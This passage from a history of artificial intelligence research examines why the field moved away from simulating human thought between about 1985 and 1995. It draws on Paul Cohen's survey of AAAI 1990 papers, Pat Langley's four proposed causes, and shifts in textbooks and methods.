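D is the distance to the target, W is its width, and a and b are constants estimated from data. Doubling the distance adds b seconds to the predicted time, and so does halving the width. The law predicts the time accurately, but it can't carry out the movement. Newell, Shaw and Simon had wanted a theory that could both predict behavior and perform the task. By Rosenbloom and Forbus's account, psychologists now often accept prediction alone, and Gentner complains that reviewers for the journal and the conference expect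 every paper to include an experiment on people. Psychology therefore also contributed to the separation, by making it harder to publish a program without new human data.

### What AAAI accepted in 1990

According to AAAI, researchers submitted 926 papers to its 1990 conference. It accepted 160. Paul Cohen of the University of Massachusetts read 150 of these and recorded what each one did. His report, *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (1991), describes two kinds of research with little overlap.

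| | Model-centred | System-centred |
|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 104 | 37 |
| What the researchers did | defined formal models, proved theorems, analysed algorithms | built large programs out of several parts |
| Usual examples | abstract puzzles, or none | tasks that people face, or simulations of them |
| Share that analysed their results in some way | 79% | 43% |
| Share that showed performance over several trials | 30% | 22% |

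Eight papers combined the two approaches and one fitted neither. Only 45 of the 150 papers demonstrated performance systematically, and only 25 offered a hypothesis or prediction beyond the claim that a method would work. Cohen thought system builders mostly showed that something ran, without explaining why or when it would fail, while theorists often studied problems that might never arise in practice.

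Cohen did not record whether anyone had compared a program with people, so his data cannot show how common cognitive simulation was in 1990. He also classified all the papers himself, and nobody checked whether a second reader would agree. The way he set up the survey is still informative, because he took the aim of AI to be the design and analysis of intelligent computer systems and discussed the field's methods at length without treating the explanation of human thought as one of its goals.

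Some research still compared programs with people. One paper described E*, a program that looked for mathematical functions in scientific data. On data sets from early volumes of the *Physical Review*, it had about a 30% chance of giving the same answer as the scientist who had published the data. The passage that Cohen quotes compares only the answers and includes nothing about how the scientists reached theirs.

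The survey also weakens the case that measurement drove out the study of people. Fewer than a third of the 1990 papers demonstrated performance, which suggests that researchers outside speech recognition did not yet normally judge work by scores on common tests. DARPA had just held a workshop on such tests, but Cohen doubted their value. He thought they would produce more demonstrations but no more hypotheses, because researchers lacked predictions to test.

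### Langley's four causes

Pat Langley worked with Simon on programs that rediscovered scientific laws, and he has argued for years that AI should renew its ties with psychology. In 2011 he organised a symposium to take up the original goals of AI again, which, as EIS Blog's *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems* (2011) records, opened with a discussion of why the field had gone astray. Nirenburg and Clark (2017), in *Editorial Introduction to the Special Articles in the Winter Issue*, quote his view of 2012 that mainstream AI had "largely abandoned" the goal of understanding the mind. In a set of slides, Langley, in *Intelligent Behavior in Humans and Machines*, names four causes:

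- the commercial success of specialised AI, which encouraged narrow problems;
- faster processors and larger memories, which favoured blind search and statistics;
- an obsession with quantitative measures, which encouraged "mindless 'bakeoffs'";
- formal habits from computer science, which favoured simple tasks with guaranteed solutions.

Commercial success explains at most part of the field's turn away from psychology. XCON was in use by 1980, early enough that commercial success could have contributed, but researchers did not return to psychology when the market for expert systems failed. Feigenbaum's argument for specialised knowledge was also older than that market, and it drew support from research on human experts.

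Faster machines clearly mattered in chess and in IBM's work on speech. They were not always necessary, since Wang's program beat the Logic Theorist mainly through a better algorithm. Speed also does not itself favour one aim over another, since psychologists can use fast computers to run larger models of the mind. But faster machines let programs perform well using methods unrelated to human thought, which removed a practical reason for studying it.

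**Measurement** is well supported as a cause in some areas. DARPA's shared-task evaluations changed research on speech and language. Langley (1997), in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, described a similar change among machine-learning researchers. In 1986 most of them recognised only methods that learned logical rules or decision trees. Ten years later they accepted any method that improved with experience, including several from statistics and pattern recognition, but they had narrowed their attention to simple tasks such as sorting examples into classes. He gave three reasons: a public collection of data sets at the University of California, Irvine, had made such experiments easy, companies wanted to find patterns in their records, and some methods had elegant mathematics. Langley was writing at the time of the change, so his account is better evidence than a later recollection.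 However, Cohen's survey suggests that measurement spread through the rest of AI only after 1990, too late to have started the change in the field's aims.

**Formalism** fits Cohen's figures best. Model-centred papers outnumbered the others by more than two to one, and the most common form of analysis was a proof of how long an algorithm could take in the worst case. Ronald Brachman, who gave a lecture at the same conference, complained that a formal semantics had become "an obligatory accompaniment" to any new system for representing knowledge. Langley is less convincing when he suggests that these habits came from outside the field, since McCarthy, one of its founders, had worked this way since 1959.

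Langley has a stake in the argument, and his slides list causes without weighing them against each other. Haigh's history suggests a cause that Langley leaves out, that the boundaries of AI moved. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon founded the leading laboratories inside what became the top American computer science departments. By the 1980s AI was a standard part of a computer science degree, and its textbooks had dropped neural networks. Researchers in pattern recognition had long formed a separate community, often in engineering schools, and IBM did not call its work on speech AI. In the 1990s AI researchers took up the methods of both groups, neither of which had been trying to explain human thought.

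A field's typical aim can change as the field grows, even if nobody changes their mind. SIGART's membership nearly tripled between 1973 and 1978. If, hypothetically, 100 members had been closely studying human thinking in both years, their share of the membership would have fallen from 8% to 3%. Most of the newcomers of the next decade arrived during a boom in practical applications.

### Was anything abandoned?

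Some would say that the field had nothing to abandon, because only a minority of researchers ever tried to simulate human thought closely. On this view, the typical AI researcher of 1995 had not given up anything that the typical researcher of 1965 did. Newell wrote in 1983 that only a few researchers had ever wanted to check programs against experimental data. Langley concedes in his slides that some early researchers took human intelligence as an inspiration "without trying to model the details".

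This is right about most researchers but wrong about the field's standards. In 1963 Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman edited *Computers and Thought*, the first major collection of papers on AI. One of its two main parts was "Simulation of Cognitive Processes", so the book presented explaining human thought as half of the subject. Russell and Norvig's 1995 textbook presented it as one of four possible aims and pursued a different one. The minority who studied human thought in the 1960s also included people who set the direction of the field, while their successors published mostly for psychologists.

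The field also lost a looser link to psychology. Many early researchers who never ran an experiment still knew what psychologists had found and took ideas from it. Langley (2022), in *The Computational Gauntlet of Human-Like Learning*, writes that early work on machine learning was in close contact with results from cognitive psychology but that later work is not. No study has counted such borrowings over the whole period, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

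### 1985, 1990 and 1995

By 1985 performance had become the main aim in tournament chess and commercial expert systems. The methods had changed much less. Most AI programs still used heuristics or condition-action rules, as Newell and Simon's models of human thinking had. The journal *Cognitive Science* still attracted many computer scientists, and the main work on the past tense of verbs had not yet appeared.

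By 1990 the market for expert systems had failed and Pearl had published his book. IBM was using word counts to translate French, and speech research groups were competing on the same recordings. Researchers at AAAI were proving theorems and building systems, but most did not yet measure performance carefully. When Newell argued for a unified theory of the mind in his 1990 book, most of the field no longer shared his aim.

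By 1995 the field's methods had changed along with its aim. Statistical parsing had displaced hand-written grammars, machine learning had absorbed ideas from statistics, and the new textbook defined AI without mentioning people. Neural networks took up one of its 27 chapters. Cognitive simulation continued under another name and for different readers. Richman, Staszewski and Simon, for example, published their description of EPAM IV that year in *Psychological Review*.
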